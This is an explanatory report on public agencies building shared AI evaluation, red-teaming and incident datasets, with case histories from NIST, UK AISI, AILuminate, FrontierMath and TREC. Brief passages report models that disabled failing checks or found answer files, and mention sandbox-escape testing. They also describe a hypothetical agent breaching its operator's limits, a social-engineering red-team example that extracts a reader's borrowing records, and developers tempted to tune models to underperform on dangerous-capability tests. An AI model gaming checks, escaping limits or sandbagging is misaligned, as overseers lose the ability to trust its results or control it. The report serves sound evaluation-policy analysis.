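# Public agencies as producers of shared AI evaluation and red-teaming datasets

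## What counts as a publicly produced safety dataset?

An AI safety dataset is recorded material that people use to find out whether an AI model is dangerous, unreliable or easy to misuse. Some datasets contain test questions, some record attempts to make a model misbehave, and others describe harm that an AI system has caused or nearly caused. Companies, universities and charities produce these datasets. Governments now produce them too, because they have begun to test AI models themselves. This raises the question of whether public agencies should build and maintain safety datasets for everyone to use.

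In the United States, the work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. NIST says its Information Technology Laboratory has run evaluations for decades in fields such as biometrics and information retrieval. The laboratory gives every entrant the same tasks, data and metrics, and tests only what owners choose to submit.

NIST's AI testing centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026, following an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence", it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dinner (2026) describes the order in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The centre's mission changed with its name. NIST (2025) made it industry's main point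 of contact in government for testing, and it now focuses on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models for dangerous abilities. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it narrowed its focus to security threats and crime. Its catalogue of its work since 2024 includes software and question sets it has made freely available.

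### Exam papers, attack logs and accident reports

An evaluation dataset, which researchers often call a benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with answers or a scoring method, that a tester uses to measure an AI model. The governments that test AI share a vocabulary for its parts, set out in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide calls each question or problem a "test item". The simplest kind is a multiple-choice question, such as "How many legs does a spider have, six, eight or ten?" The answer key lists "eight", and a line of code compares the model's choice with the key.

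Many useful questions have no single right answer, and for those the dataset needs a rubric, a grading scheme that lists a few score levels and what an answer must contain to reach each one. If a question asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, an answer might earn no points if it names no acid, one point if it suggests vinegar, and two if it also mentions rinsing the kettle afterwards. A person or a second language model can apply the rubric. The Network advises testers who use a model to grade answers to compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample, so a careful dataset needs some human-graded answers as well as questions.

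Testers also need to divide up the items. They try out different prompts and settings to get a fair performance from a model, and if they do this on the same questions that produce the final score, the score overstates the model's ability. The Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, that testers set aside a handful of items for first experiments, use 70 to 80% for tuning and keep the remaining 20 to 30%, perhaps 50 questions out of 200, for the reported result.

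A dataset for testing AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, must include a software environment, not just questions and answers. The environment is usually an isolated computer, or "sandbox", stocked with files and programs. A harmless example would include a folder containing a small calendar program that wrongly gives every year a 29 February, a request to fix the program, and automatic checks that run after the agent finishes. Flaws in the environment make the results unreliable, as a wrong answer key would. The Network's guide warns of models that found solution files left in the testing environment, disabled the checks they were failing or looked up the answers online.

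A model's answers to fixed questions reveal little about what happens when determined or careless people use it. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that benchmarks in general have this problem. Most pair one query with one reply, and they measure the immediate output but not how people act on it. The researchers recommend red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, as one of several remedies because it provides data on adversarial use.

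A red-teaming exercise produces a red-team corpus, which is a collection of attempts to make a model misbehave, with the model's replies and judgements of those replies. For example, a library might instruct its chat assistant never to disclose what a reader has borrowed. A tester claims to be a reader's brother, says he has offered to return her books, and asks which ones to look for. The assistant lists three titles. Two of three reviewers mark the reply as a breach of privacy, and the third marks it as borderline. The corpus entry consists of the attempt, the reply and all three verdicts. Ideally, it also includes the assistant's instructions and the model's version, because without them nobody could repeat the attempt or say what rule the assistant had broken.

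People judged the result of the brother's request afterwards, without an answer key written in advance, and the questions they were asked shape the data as much as the attack does. NIST (2025), reporting on a pilot called ARIA that tested generative AI applications, uses the term "assessment items" for the questions in its annotation forms and questionnaires. The assessors answered these items, whereas the items in an ordinary benchmark go to the model. Some parts of a red-team corpus also stay useful longer than others. The library assistant's reply is evidence about one model on one day, but the brother's story can be given to next year's model too, and it becomes an item in an evaluation dataset once somebody adds a rule for scoring the reply.

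An incident record is a structured report of harm, or of a near miss, involving an AI system, whether in ordinary use or during a test. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual of a non-governmental archive, gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If several newspapers covered the event, the archive's editors would treat each article as evidence and write one record, typically a paragraph of about 500 characters, with fields for the date, the developer, the organisation that deployed the robot, the system involved and whoever it nearly hurt. If the robot had detected its own abnormal movement and shut down, the editors would usually leave the event out, because a built-in safeguard had worked as designed. The editors also record allegations without judging whether they are true.

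The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, would instead classify the robot as a hazard. In a paper for the organisation, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) use "incident" only for events that led to harm and "hazard" for those that plausibly could have. Their form has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's part in the event, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

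*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST's CAISSI wrote with the NSA and CISA for organisations that train or test advanced agents, uses yet another definition. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and breaches the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A robot controlled by an AI agent could qualify if it forced its way out of its permitted area in an empty warehouse. Because definitions differ, two archives could each cover the same year completely and still report very different numbers of incidents.

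### Publishing a score and keeping the questions

An agency can announce that it has tested a model without releasing a dataset. NIST lists several assessments that CAISI carried out in 2026 on Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Findings like these can help a business choose between models, but a researcher who wants to run the same test on another model needs the test questions.

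NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) deliberately publishes test results without releasing the test data. The programme's road map (NIST, 2026) calls this sequestered testing: the model is brought to data that never leaves the tester's control. An outside data provider submits an original dataset that nobody else can access, together with a task to perform on it. Developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data, then publishes results that list each model's name and score, the dataset, the task, the metric and a measure of uncertainty. In the programme's *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a federal category for material that is not secret but is not for general release either. AITE is not a safety programme. Its first three tests concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in video, and it opened in July 2026 with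 results from a single model. But the arrangement does not depend on the subject, and it would suit a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something gravely harmful.

Besides the questions and the score, an evaluation has a log, which is a full record of what the tester entered and what the model returned. The International Network recommends keeping complete logs because an average score alone is hard for others to verify. Logs normally contain the questions, so an agency that releases its full logs to prove its result also releases much of its dataset.

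### What an agency can do with a dataset

"Government should build safety datasets" could mean at least five different jobs.

An agency can write the data itself. UK AISI wrote SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether AI agents can break out of the isolated computers that testers put them in, and RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose what they are when people ask. Writing the data itself gives the agency the most control over content and requires staff who know both the subject and the models.

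A public agency can pay outsiders to write evaluations. In November 2024, UK AISI launched a bounty for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools. Agencies can use such payments to get work from experts who would not join a government office, but the contract must specify who owns the result and whether the author may share it.

A public agency can host data that others have written. AITE does this privately, while UK AISI's Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of evaluations that the institute made open source in November 2024, does it publicly. The two kinds of hosting require mostly different skills. AITE needs secure computers and a queue, while an open collection needs people to review contributions and keep old code running.

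A public agency can check a dataset, whoever wrote it, for whether the answers are right, the difficulty suits current models and the items measure what the title describes. So far, much of the official work has been guidance for others who do the checking. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment in early 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. Guidance costs far less than inspecting datasets one by one, but it leaves buyers without an official judgment on whether any particular dataset is sound.

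Finally, a public agency can require firms to hand over data. This matters most for incidents, because the firm often holds the only good evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes reporting systems as carrying information from companies, users and victims to the institutions responsible for overseeing AI products. Reporting can also be voluntary. Perset and colleagues designed the OECD's form for both voluntary and mandatory schemes, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies notify the government of control incidents but leave the decision to each company.

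An agency can take on one of these jobs and decline the rest. A person might oppose officials writing test questions but be happy for them to host a secure test, or support voluntary hosting but object strongly to compulsory disclosure.

### Public money, public property, public access

"Public" is also ambiguous, because it can describe who paid for a dataset, who owns it or who may see it. In AITE, public money pays for the testing, an outside provider supplies the data, and the general public sees only scores. The AI Incident Database is run by a private body, the Responsible AI Collaborative, but anyone can read it. A government laboratory could also write, own and pay for a set of questions that fewer than fifty people ever see, which a taxpayer might reasonably call public and a researcher might reasonably call closed.

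Economists define a public good somewhat differently from all of these meanings. For them, it is something non-rival, meaning that one person's use does not diminish it, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily keep others from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. One more pedestrian does not dim the lamp, and the council cannot light the pavement for ratepayers alone.

A secret test set is non-rival, because running a tenth model through it does not use up the questions as long as they stay secret. It is also excludable, because whoever holds it can turn away any developer or researcher. Economists call a non-rival but excludable thing a club good, and the standard example is a subscription television channel. The testing service is both excludable and rival, since AITE tests models first come, first served, as capacity allows, and one developer's test delays another's.

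Giving everyone access to a dataset turns it from a club good into a public one, but it can make test questions less useful through contamination, a model's exposure to test items or answers that makes its score misleading. Suppose one model can answer 60 of 100 questions by its own ability and another can answer 70. If the weaker model has seen the questions and answers in training, it may score 95, and anyone reading the results would pick the wrong model. The dataset's text is unchanged, but it no longer measures what it did before, for every later user as well as for the developer who trained on it. The International Network therefore suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private to reduce the risk.

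Secrecy also makes a dataset harder to check. The same guide advises evaluators to read a benchmark's items where they can, but outsiders cannot do that with a sealed set. They have to trust that the agency's answers are right and its questions fair.

Incident records mostly avoid this problem because their value comes from being read. A factory manager who learns about the robot can fit an emergency switch, and the record remains just as useful to the next factory. Firms may still worry about trade secrets, and victims about privacy. Red-team corpora avoid the problem only partly. A developer can use published attacks to repair a model, but those attacks are then poor evidence of how it would handle new ones. Some entries may also contain instructions that nobody should circulate.

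## Would these datasets exist without government?

The main economic argument for public provision is that private developers will build too few shared tests, even when the tests are worth more than they cost. Suppose a test set costs $2 million to build and is worth $0.5 million to each of ten AI developers because it helps them find faults before their customers do. Together they would gain $5 million, so the test set is worth building, but a developer that built it alone and shared it would lose $1.5 million.

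The developers could split the bill. If each paid $200,000, each would come out $300,000 ahead. But if the finished set will be open to everyone, a developer gains more by refusing to pay, provided the other nine go ahead, because it then gets the full $500,000 benefit for nothing. Economists call this free-riding. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that it may affect AI safety in general, since a company pays for its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit. The invented example probably understates the problem because it counts only developers, while others, such as a hospital choosing between two models, would also gain from the test set. A government can avoid free-riding by paying for the set out of taxes.

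The case for public money is weaker if the builder can charge for access, as the owner of a sealed test set can. If ten developers each paid $300,000, the owner would take in $3 million and make a profit of $1 million. But that price would exclude a doctoral student with $1,000 to spend, even though running one more test would cost very little. Open datasets and public archives of incidents are harder to fund through fees, so the case is stronger for them.

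Developers also differ in how much they would gain. If one of the ten valued the test set at $3 million, it would build the set alone. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states could play this role for AI safety. Such a company has little reason to share the set, because sharing helps its competitors and makes a leak more likely. The other nine developers would then together miss out on $4.5 million of benefit. Since $2 million is a small sum for the largest developers, the more likely failure is that good tests are built but kept private.

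A charitable foundation could solve the problem without government by paying the $2 million and giving the test set away. But foundations choose the subjects that interest them, and they can stop paying after the first version.

### Who makes safety data now

There are many open safety datasets. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic review of them, lists 144 published between June 2018 and December 2024. Nine of these appeared by the end of 2020, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. The review covers only text datasets that anyone can download, so it omits private tests and data for image or audio models.

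Of the 144 datasets in the review, universities and non-profit organisations produced 69 without any industry authors, companies produced 30 alone, and mixed teams produced 45. Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, each contributed to 15, Meta to 13 and Anthropic to nine. Government may still have played a part, because academics often work on public grants. Three of the review's four authors, for example, had Italian and European research funding.

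The datasets have gaps in their content. Of the 144, 113 are only in English, and very few draw on natural conversations between people and models. About half are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. In 2024, 34 of the 59 new datasets took some or all of their content from older ones. Röttger and colleagues see this as a sign that the field is maturing, but it could equally mean that original data is expensive to write.

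AI laboratories release some data. Anthropic, for instance, published two large red-teaming datasets in 2022. But developers often test their own models on data they keep private. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 releases of leading models, chosen from a public ranking in July 2024, and found that developers reported safety results for only 16. For 11 of those 16, developers used undisclosed data, and for three of those 11 they reported no other safety results. Across all 29 releases, developers used just 14 of the open datasets. The most popular, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, was used for eight releases.

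These figures are more than two years old, and practice may have changed. But they suggest that the market lacked a common test that many developers would use and somebody would keep up to date.

### AILuminate, a test built by a consortium

AILuminate comes closest to a dataset whose cost developers share. MLCommons, the non-profit consortium that owns it, had more than 125 members when it launched the benchmark in December 2024, according to AIwire (2024). The benchmark consists of prompts that invite a chatbot to produce dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable content in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons.

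*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MLCommons consortium built its benchmark. Volunteers led eight workstreams, and more than 100 researchers and engineers worked to fix flaws in an earlier version (*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, 2025). MLCommons paid three suppliers to write the prompts and two companies to label models' replies.

The first English version had 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for the official test. MLCommons published a tenth of the practice prompts and offered the rest on request, though it now describes the whole practice set as public. It keeps the official prompts secret, with others in reserve to replace them, and does not disclose the exact combination of AI models that grades the replies. Developers who had the grader could use it to block every chatbot reply it would mark down, and the chatbot would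 get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

The MLCommons consortium has kept its AILuminate project going, and the family now includes tests of deliberate attacks. Its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists 59,624 prompts and 109 tested models for the family. This is good evidence that an industry body can build and extend a shared safety test without a government agency in charge.

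Industry also helped decide what counts as a good result. Ghosh and colleagues include employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA, all of which make AI models. Most grades are relative. A chatbot earns "Good" if it breaks the rules about as often as a reference system, which MLCommons derives from the two best-scoring small open models. Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, which allows a chatbot to break the rules in at most 0.1% of replies. A regulator might well want fixed limits for the other grades too. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that they held no public comment period and that the test leaves out expert attackers.

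AILuminate was not wholly private either. Its authors include staff of two US national laboratories, NASA and the European Commission's AI Office.

### FrontierMath and the developer that paid

Competing members of a consortium can at least monitor one another. Outsiders have less protection when a single developer pays for a test on which it will be scored. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but a safety test could have the same kind of contract.

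Epoch AI, a research group, announced the math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI said its o3 model had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and that Epoch AI did not say so publicly until the day OpenAI announced o3. A contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* (2025), that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and followed strict rules to keep their questions secret.

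Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a held-out set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. OpenAI could therefore study most of the test while its competitors could not.

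Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing the arrangement earlier, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that the held-out set would allow an independent check. Epoch AI defended the funding by saying that a benchmark of this quality takes substantial resources, and that it had approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed.

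Critics replied that a promise not to train on the problems is too narrow. A developer can still tune a model to the test by running each experimental version on it and keeping the changes that raise the score. One contributing mathematician doubted that even a written promise would help much, since outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI had kept it.

The evidence that OpenAI gained an unfair advantage is weak. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was legitimate but said he could not vouch for it before an independent test. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that when Epoch AI ran that test in April 2025, o3 did worse than OpenAI had reported. But differences in how testers set up a model can also change its score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* covers 48 still harder problems, of which OpenAI could see 28. GPT-5 Pro later solved three of those 28 (11%) and five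 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held out (25%). The numbers are tiny, but if OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, one would expect the model to have done better on those than on the held-out ones.

Developers would be tempted to score low on a dangerous-capability evaluation. A developer that had the questions could train its model to refuse those and little else. MLCommons prohibits a similar practice, tuning a system to selectively refuse AILuminate's topics, and developers that break its rules risk a permanent ban.

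Epoch AI has since tried a different arrangement. A grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences supported its *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. The problems are public. Epoch AI charges for the checking programs but promises to offer them to everyone on the same terms. This removes most of the conflict of interest without requiring government involvement.

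### What only a state can bring

Writing some tests requires knowledge that private groups cannot lawfully obtain. For example, someone writing questions about nuclear weapons design may need to know which details are both accurate and secret. Governments employ people who know this, and their national laboratories have secure workplaces. Such access matters less in other fields, and researchers outside government built WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, which measure hazardous scientific knowledge, without classified material.

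A state can also compel companies to share information. A 2023 order from President Biden required US developers to give the government safety-test results before releasing certain powerful models. President Trump ended this requirement in January 2025, which shows that such powers depend on continued political support. Agencies can also get substantial access by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release.

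Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that only a government agency has the convening power and authority to bring all the relevant parties together. AILuminate is a counterexample on convening power, since MLCommons brought competing companies together without any legal authority. The argument about authority is stronger, because neither MLCommons nor Epoch AI can order a developer to hand over an incident report.

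### Produce, commission or buy

A government may crowd out private work whether it writes a dataset, commissions one or buys an existing one. Suppose six of the ten developers in the invented example were about to put up the $2 million when an agency announced it would build the test set. They would keep their money, taxpayers would spend $2 million, and the result would be the same test set the developers would have funded. Public money therefore adds most where nobody else is about to pay, for instance for tests in neglected languages or on classified subjects.

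Government purchasing can also be slow. MLCommons, a private body, considered more than 25 possible suppliers, invited six full proposals and held two rounds of interviews before it chose three. A public tender could easily take longer, and developers might replace the models the agency wanted to test before it is finished. Standing contracts, signed before anyone needs a particular test, would reduce the delay.

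In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), the data company Scale AI proposes that agencies choose the risks to examine and interpret the results, outside evaluators build and run the tests, and developers provide early access to their models. Scale AI says this could start immediately, with no new laws or agencies, and that the US could then assess a new Chinese model within days.

Scale AI has a commercial interest because it builds evaluations, has worked with CAISI since February 2025, and would be a natural candidate for the contracts. It also works for leading AI developers, so an agency that hired it might be paying the firm to examine the firm's own customers. One remedy is to stop evaluators and developers from choosing each other. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a neutral body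 to accredit evaluators, fund them and assign them to audits.

Scale AI's interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and commissioning has the real advantage of letting the buyer write the contract. MLCommons owns every AILuminate prompt and forbids its suppliers from licensing the same data to anyone else. A public agency could have funded FrontierMath on similar terms and kept the solutions from every developer. One commenter on the original complaint estimated that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million. That is probably too high, because the commenter assumed about 1,000 problems and OpenAI had commissioned 300.

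An agency that commissions a test still needs staff who can judge it. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, yet in June 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected or removed 42% of them. An agency without its own experts could pay for a test with that many errors and never find out. Employing those experts reduces what the agency saves by commissioning the test.

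Buying is the quickest option and makes sense for ordinary chatbot hazards, which AILuminate already covers. Agencies have the best reason to write data themselves when the subject is classified. For most subjects in between, commissioning looks better, provided that the agency owns the data and no developer sees the answers.

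## What happened when standards bodies built test data before?

Since the 1980s, US agencies have paid for shared test data in speech, handwriting and face recognition, text search, and computer security. Most of these projects used the common task method, in which one organisation chooses the data, the task and the metric (the rule for turning results into a score), and many teams compete. Because every team takes the same test, a large difference in scores should reflect a difference between the systems.

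The method took a few attempts to get right. According to a history by Geoffrois (2005), speech researchers in the 1970s tested their systems on the same task but with different recordings, so nobody could compare the scores. A NATO group produced common recordings in the early 1980s, but teams had no strong incentive to use them. In the mid-1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran its first evaluation campaign with what is now NIST. DARPA could supply the incentive because it funded many of the teams. By 1987 the organisers had written rules, set out in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987).

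### TREC and the trick of pooling

The best-documented success is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), NIST's yearly evaluation of text-search systems. Before it began in 1992, the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, and companies doubted that results on so few documents would hold for millions. For this reason, the search firm DIALOG turned down the computer scientist Gerard Salton's methods in the late 1980s. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) describe this history in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, a study that NIST commissioned from the research firm RTI International.

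According to NIST, DARPA asked it in 1990 for a collection of about a million documents. Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, built one with about 750,000 and persuaded DARPA to let everyone use it. About 25 organisations took part in the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC).

A TREC test collection consists of documents, a set of queries, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. Suppose the query is "damage to railways by beavers" and the collection contains ten relevant documents. A system returns eight documents, six of them relevant. Its precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, is 75%. Its recall, the share of relevant documents that it found, is 60%.

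To calculate recall, somebody has to know that there are ten relevant articles. At 30 seconds per document, a person would need 6,250 hours to read all 750,000, or about three working years for one query. TREC avoids this with pooling, a method that the Cambridge researcher Karen Spärck Jones proposed in the 1970s. Each competing system ranks documents by estimated relevance, and the organisers merge the first 100 from each list and remove duplicates. A human assessor then judges only the documents in this pool. With 25 systems the pool can't exceed 2,500 documents, so at the same speed the work takes at most 21 hours. In practice it takes less, because good systems find many of the same documents.

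Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant. This is usually a fair guess, since 25 systems all ranked those documents low or missed them. But a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that the others missed. Pooling therefore works best when the competing systems use varied methods, because similar systems tend to miss the same documents.

Each round takes a year. Researchers propose new tasks, called tracks, in November, and a committee chooses among them in December. Teams receive the documents around March and the queries in late spring, then have six to eight weeks to return their results, which leaves little time to adapt a system to the queries. Assessors, many of them former intelligence analysts, judge the pools. The teams meet at NIST the following November to discuss what worked and what failed. Researchers who didn't take part can also use the collections.

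Universities and companies built many of the document sets, while NIST concentrated on the evaluation method. NIST also kept changing the tasks. Its *SDR Evaluation Approach*, a summary of its test for searching recorded speech, recommends starting with a task teams can do, then making it more realistic and difficult each year. TREC ended its original search task after 1999 and moved on to others, including tasks on spam, legal documents and genomics.

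### What was TREC worth?

Rowe and colleagues estimated that each dollar spent on TREC from 1991 to 2009 returned $3.35 to $5.07, after discounting at 7% a year. NIST has since quoted these figures in presentations. The programme cost about $29 million in 2009 dollars, including $11.2 million from NIST, $5.9 million from DARPA and $10.1 million from other agencies, among them the NSA and CIA. The study's text also gives a total of $41.7 million, but its cost table adds up to $29 million, the figure Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) later used.

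The benefits were harder to measure, since nobody buys or sells TREC's resources as such. The study used contingent valuation, a survey method economists often use to value clean air and water. Researchers said whether TREC had contributed at least a certain sum to their organisation's work, and the sum then went up after a yes or down after a no.

The opening sum depended on the size of the organisation. For a company with ten search researchers that had used TREC for ten years, Rowe and colleagues valued each researcher at about $146,000 a year, including overheads. They took half of that, or $730,000 for all ten, added $200,000, their figure for a company's membership of a data consortium, and multiplied the total by ten years. The first question would therefore have been whether TREC had contributed at least $9.3 million. Respondents with no clear idea of the answer may well settle near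 the first number they see. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which economists call starting-point bias, and say they expected too few respondents for a better design.

The survey drew 404 responses, and the estimate uses the 93 from people who said they worked for US organisations. Respondents reported benefits of $105 million before discounting, of which $90 million was reported by only 28 people at companies. The higher ratio, $5.07, assumes that organisations that did not respond gained as much per dollar of research spending as those that did, while the lower ratio assumes that they gained nothing. The higher ratio's assumption seems generous, because the survey went out through the mailing lists of TREC and of a search-research society, and people who found TREC useful were probably more likely to reply.

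The study also left out some costs, counting participants' travel and fees but not their working time, on the grounds that they would have spent that time on research anyway. It compared the real world with one in which no agency ever created anything like TREC, although its interviews suggested that an agency might eventually have done so. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, recommends that evaluators look for a comparison group and control for other causes of change. The TREC study had no comparison group. Its ratio is imprecise and is best read as evidence that users valued TREC at more than it cost.

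Other evidence, which does not depend on guesses about money, also suggests that TREC helped. A 1997 analysis ran successive years' systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly. Eric Brewer, a Berkeley professor, built the search engine Inktomi around a formula that another Berkeley researcher had published at TREC. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving research on search. But he also said that it had less influence on web search after the early 2000s, because its collections had not kept up in size with those that search companies used.

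### MNIST and a test that outlived its purpose

NIST's best-known contribution to AI is a dataset of handwritten digits that outsiders rebuilt. The agency collected the digits around 1990 to help computers read forms. One set came from Census Bureau employees and another from high-school students. NIST intended the first for training and the second for testing, but the employees wrote more neatly, so a system could do well on one set and badly on the other for reasons that had little to do with the system's quality.

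Later in the 1990s, Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges mixed the two sources in equal parts, standardised the images and released the result as MNIST, or "modified NIST". It has 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. They could repair the dataset because NIST had let others obtain and alter the images.

In 1998 a simple classifier misread about 12% of the test digits, and the best neural network misread 0.7%. By 2013 the best systems had an error rate of about 0.2%, or 20 errors in 10,000. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish good systems from better ones. A difference of three errors could easily be luck, and a few of the remaining digits are so badly written that people disagree about them.

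MNIST remained popular anyway. It is free and small, and a student can train a model on it in minutes, so it became a standard exercise and a quick check that new code works. These uses are fine as long as nobody treats a high score as notable. The risk is greater with a safety test. If every chatbot refuses 99.8% of the requests in an old test, a company can truthfully advertise its score, and a customer may not know that every competitor has the same one. The agency that publishes a test should therefore also say when the test is no longer informative.

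Two decades of reuse did little damage to MNIST as a way of ranking systems. In 2019, Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou reconstructed 50,000 test digits that the original team had prepared but never distributed. Classifiers did slightly worse on these than on the 10,000 published test digits, but their ranking stayed much the same. Language models are at greater risk of contamination because developers train them on vast amounts of internet text, which can include test data.

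### Face recognition and the people in the photographs

NIST handles face recognition differently. It has tested commercial systems since 2000. In the current programme, developers send NIST compiled software, which it runs on photographs they never see. NIST's 2026 AITE programme extends this use of sequestered test data to other subjects.

NIST's face recognition tests have given buyers facts they could hardly have got from vendors. In 2018 NIST reported that the best system failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a large database, compared with 4% in 2014. In 2019 it published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The gap varied greatly between algorithms,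 so a police force or an airport could use the results to choose one with a smaller gap.

NIST could run tests of this size because other parts of government already had the photographs. The photographs came from visa applications, border crossings and arrests, and the people in them had not agreed to help test commercial software. In March 2019, Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont criticised the practice in *Slate*, pointing out that the programme's tests had used images of visa applicants, of people who had been arrested and later died, and of sexually exploited children.

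NIST replied that other agencies had collected the data for their own missions, and that it had used the data in line with regulations and after review under its rules for protecting human subjects. It said the Department of Homeland Security had kept the images of exploited children and never transferred them to NIST. That test was meant to assess software that might help investigators identify victims.

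The last point is a serious defence, since those children had more to gain from better software than almost anyone. But the reply addresses who held the images and whether the law allowed their use, while the critics' main complaint was about consent. Keeping data secret from vendors protects the people in it from further exposure but gives them no say in its use. An agency that built safety datasets from real chatbot conversations, or from reports by people harmed by an AI system, would face the same objection. It would be wise to ask permission when it collects the material, because finding millions of people afterwards is nearly impossible.

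### A realistic-looking test that misled a field

An intrusion detector is a program that monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. In 1998 and 1999, DARPA paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to create shared data for testing such programs. Real network traffic contains private emails and passwords, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base and added attacks. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000) report in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that eight sites took part in the second round, which included more than 200 attacks of 58 types.

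John McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) is a long critique of the project. McHugh's most important objection was that the published record showed no sign that Lincoln Laboratory had checked whether its artificial traffic would trigger false alarms as often as real traffic does.

This matters because attacks are rare. In McHugh's example, a detector examines a million events, of which 20 are attacks. It catches all 20 but also flags 0.1% of the rest, which produces about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 98% of its alarms are false. If the real false-alarm rate were ten times higher, staff would face 10,000 useless warnings and would probably switch the detector off. Buyers therefore can't judge whether a product is usable from a test that gets this rate wrong.

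McHugh found several reasons to suspect that the simulation was unrealistic. Real networks are full of malformed messages from badly written software, but the published descriptions didn't mention any. On the four days McHugh sampled, the simulated base carried between 9 and 51 kilobits of data per second, whereas a university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. The data also contained 64 probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, and 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine, although in practice probes were by far the most common kind of attack.

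McHugh worked mainly from published documents, so the laboratory might have had better answers in its files. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested the data directly. They wrote a detector that should have been useless, because it looked at only one byte of each incoming connection request and raised an alarm if that byte had a value that was absent from the training data. One version, which read the third of the four numbers in the sender's internet address, detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official evaluation had detected between 40% and 55%.

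Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server, and the same version detected nothing. The simulated training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, while the real server had received requests from 24,924 over about ten weeks. An unfamiliar address was therefore a strong sign of an attack in the simulation, even though on a real website it usually means a new visitor.

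The project had some value. McHugh reports that several researchers credited it with much of their progress, though others said it had consumed a third to a half of their effort for little benefit. In 1999 the organisers also asked teams to explain their missed attacks and false alarms, which McHugh considered more useful than the scores.

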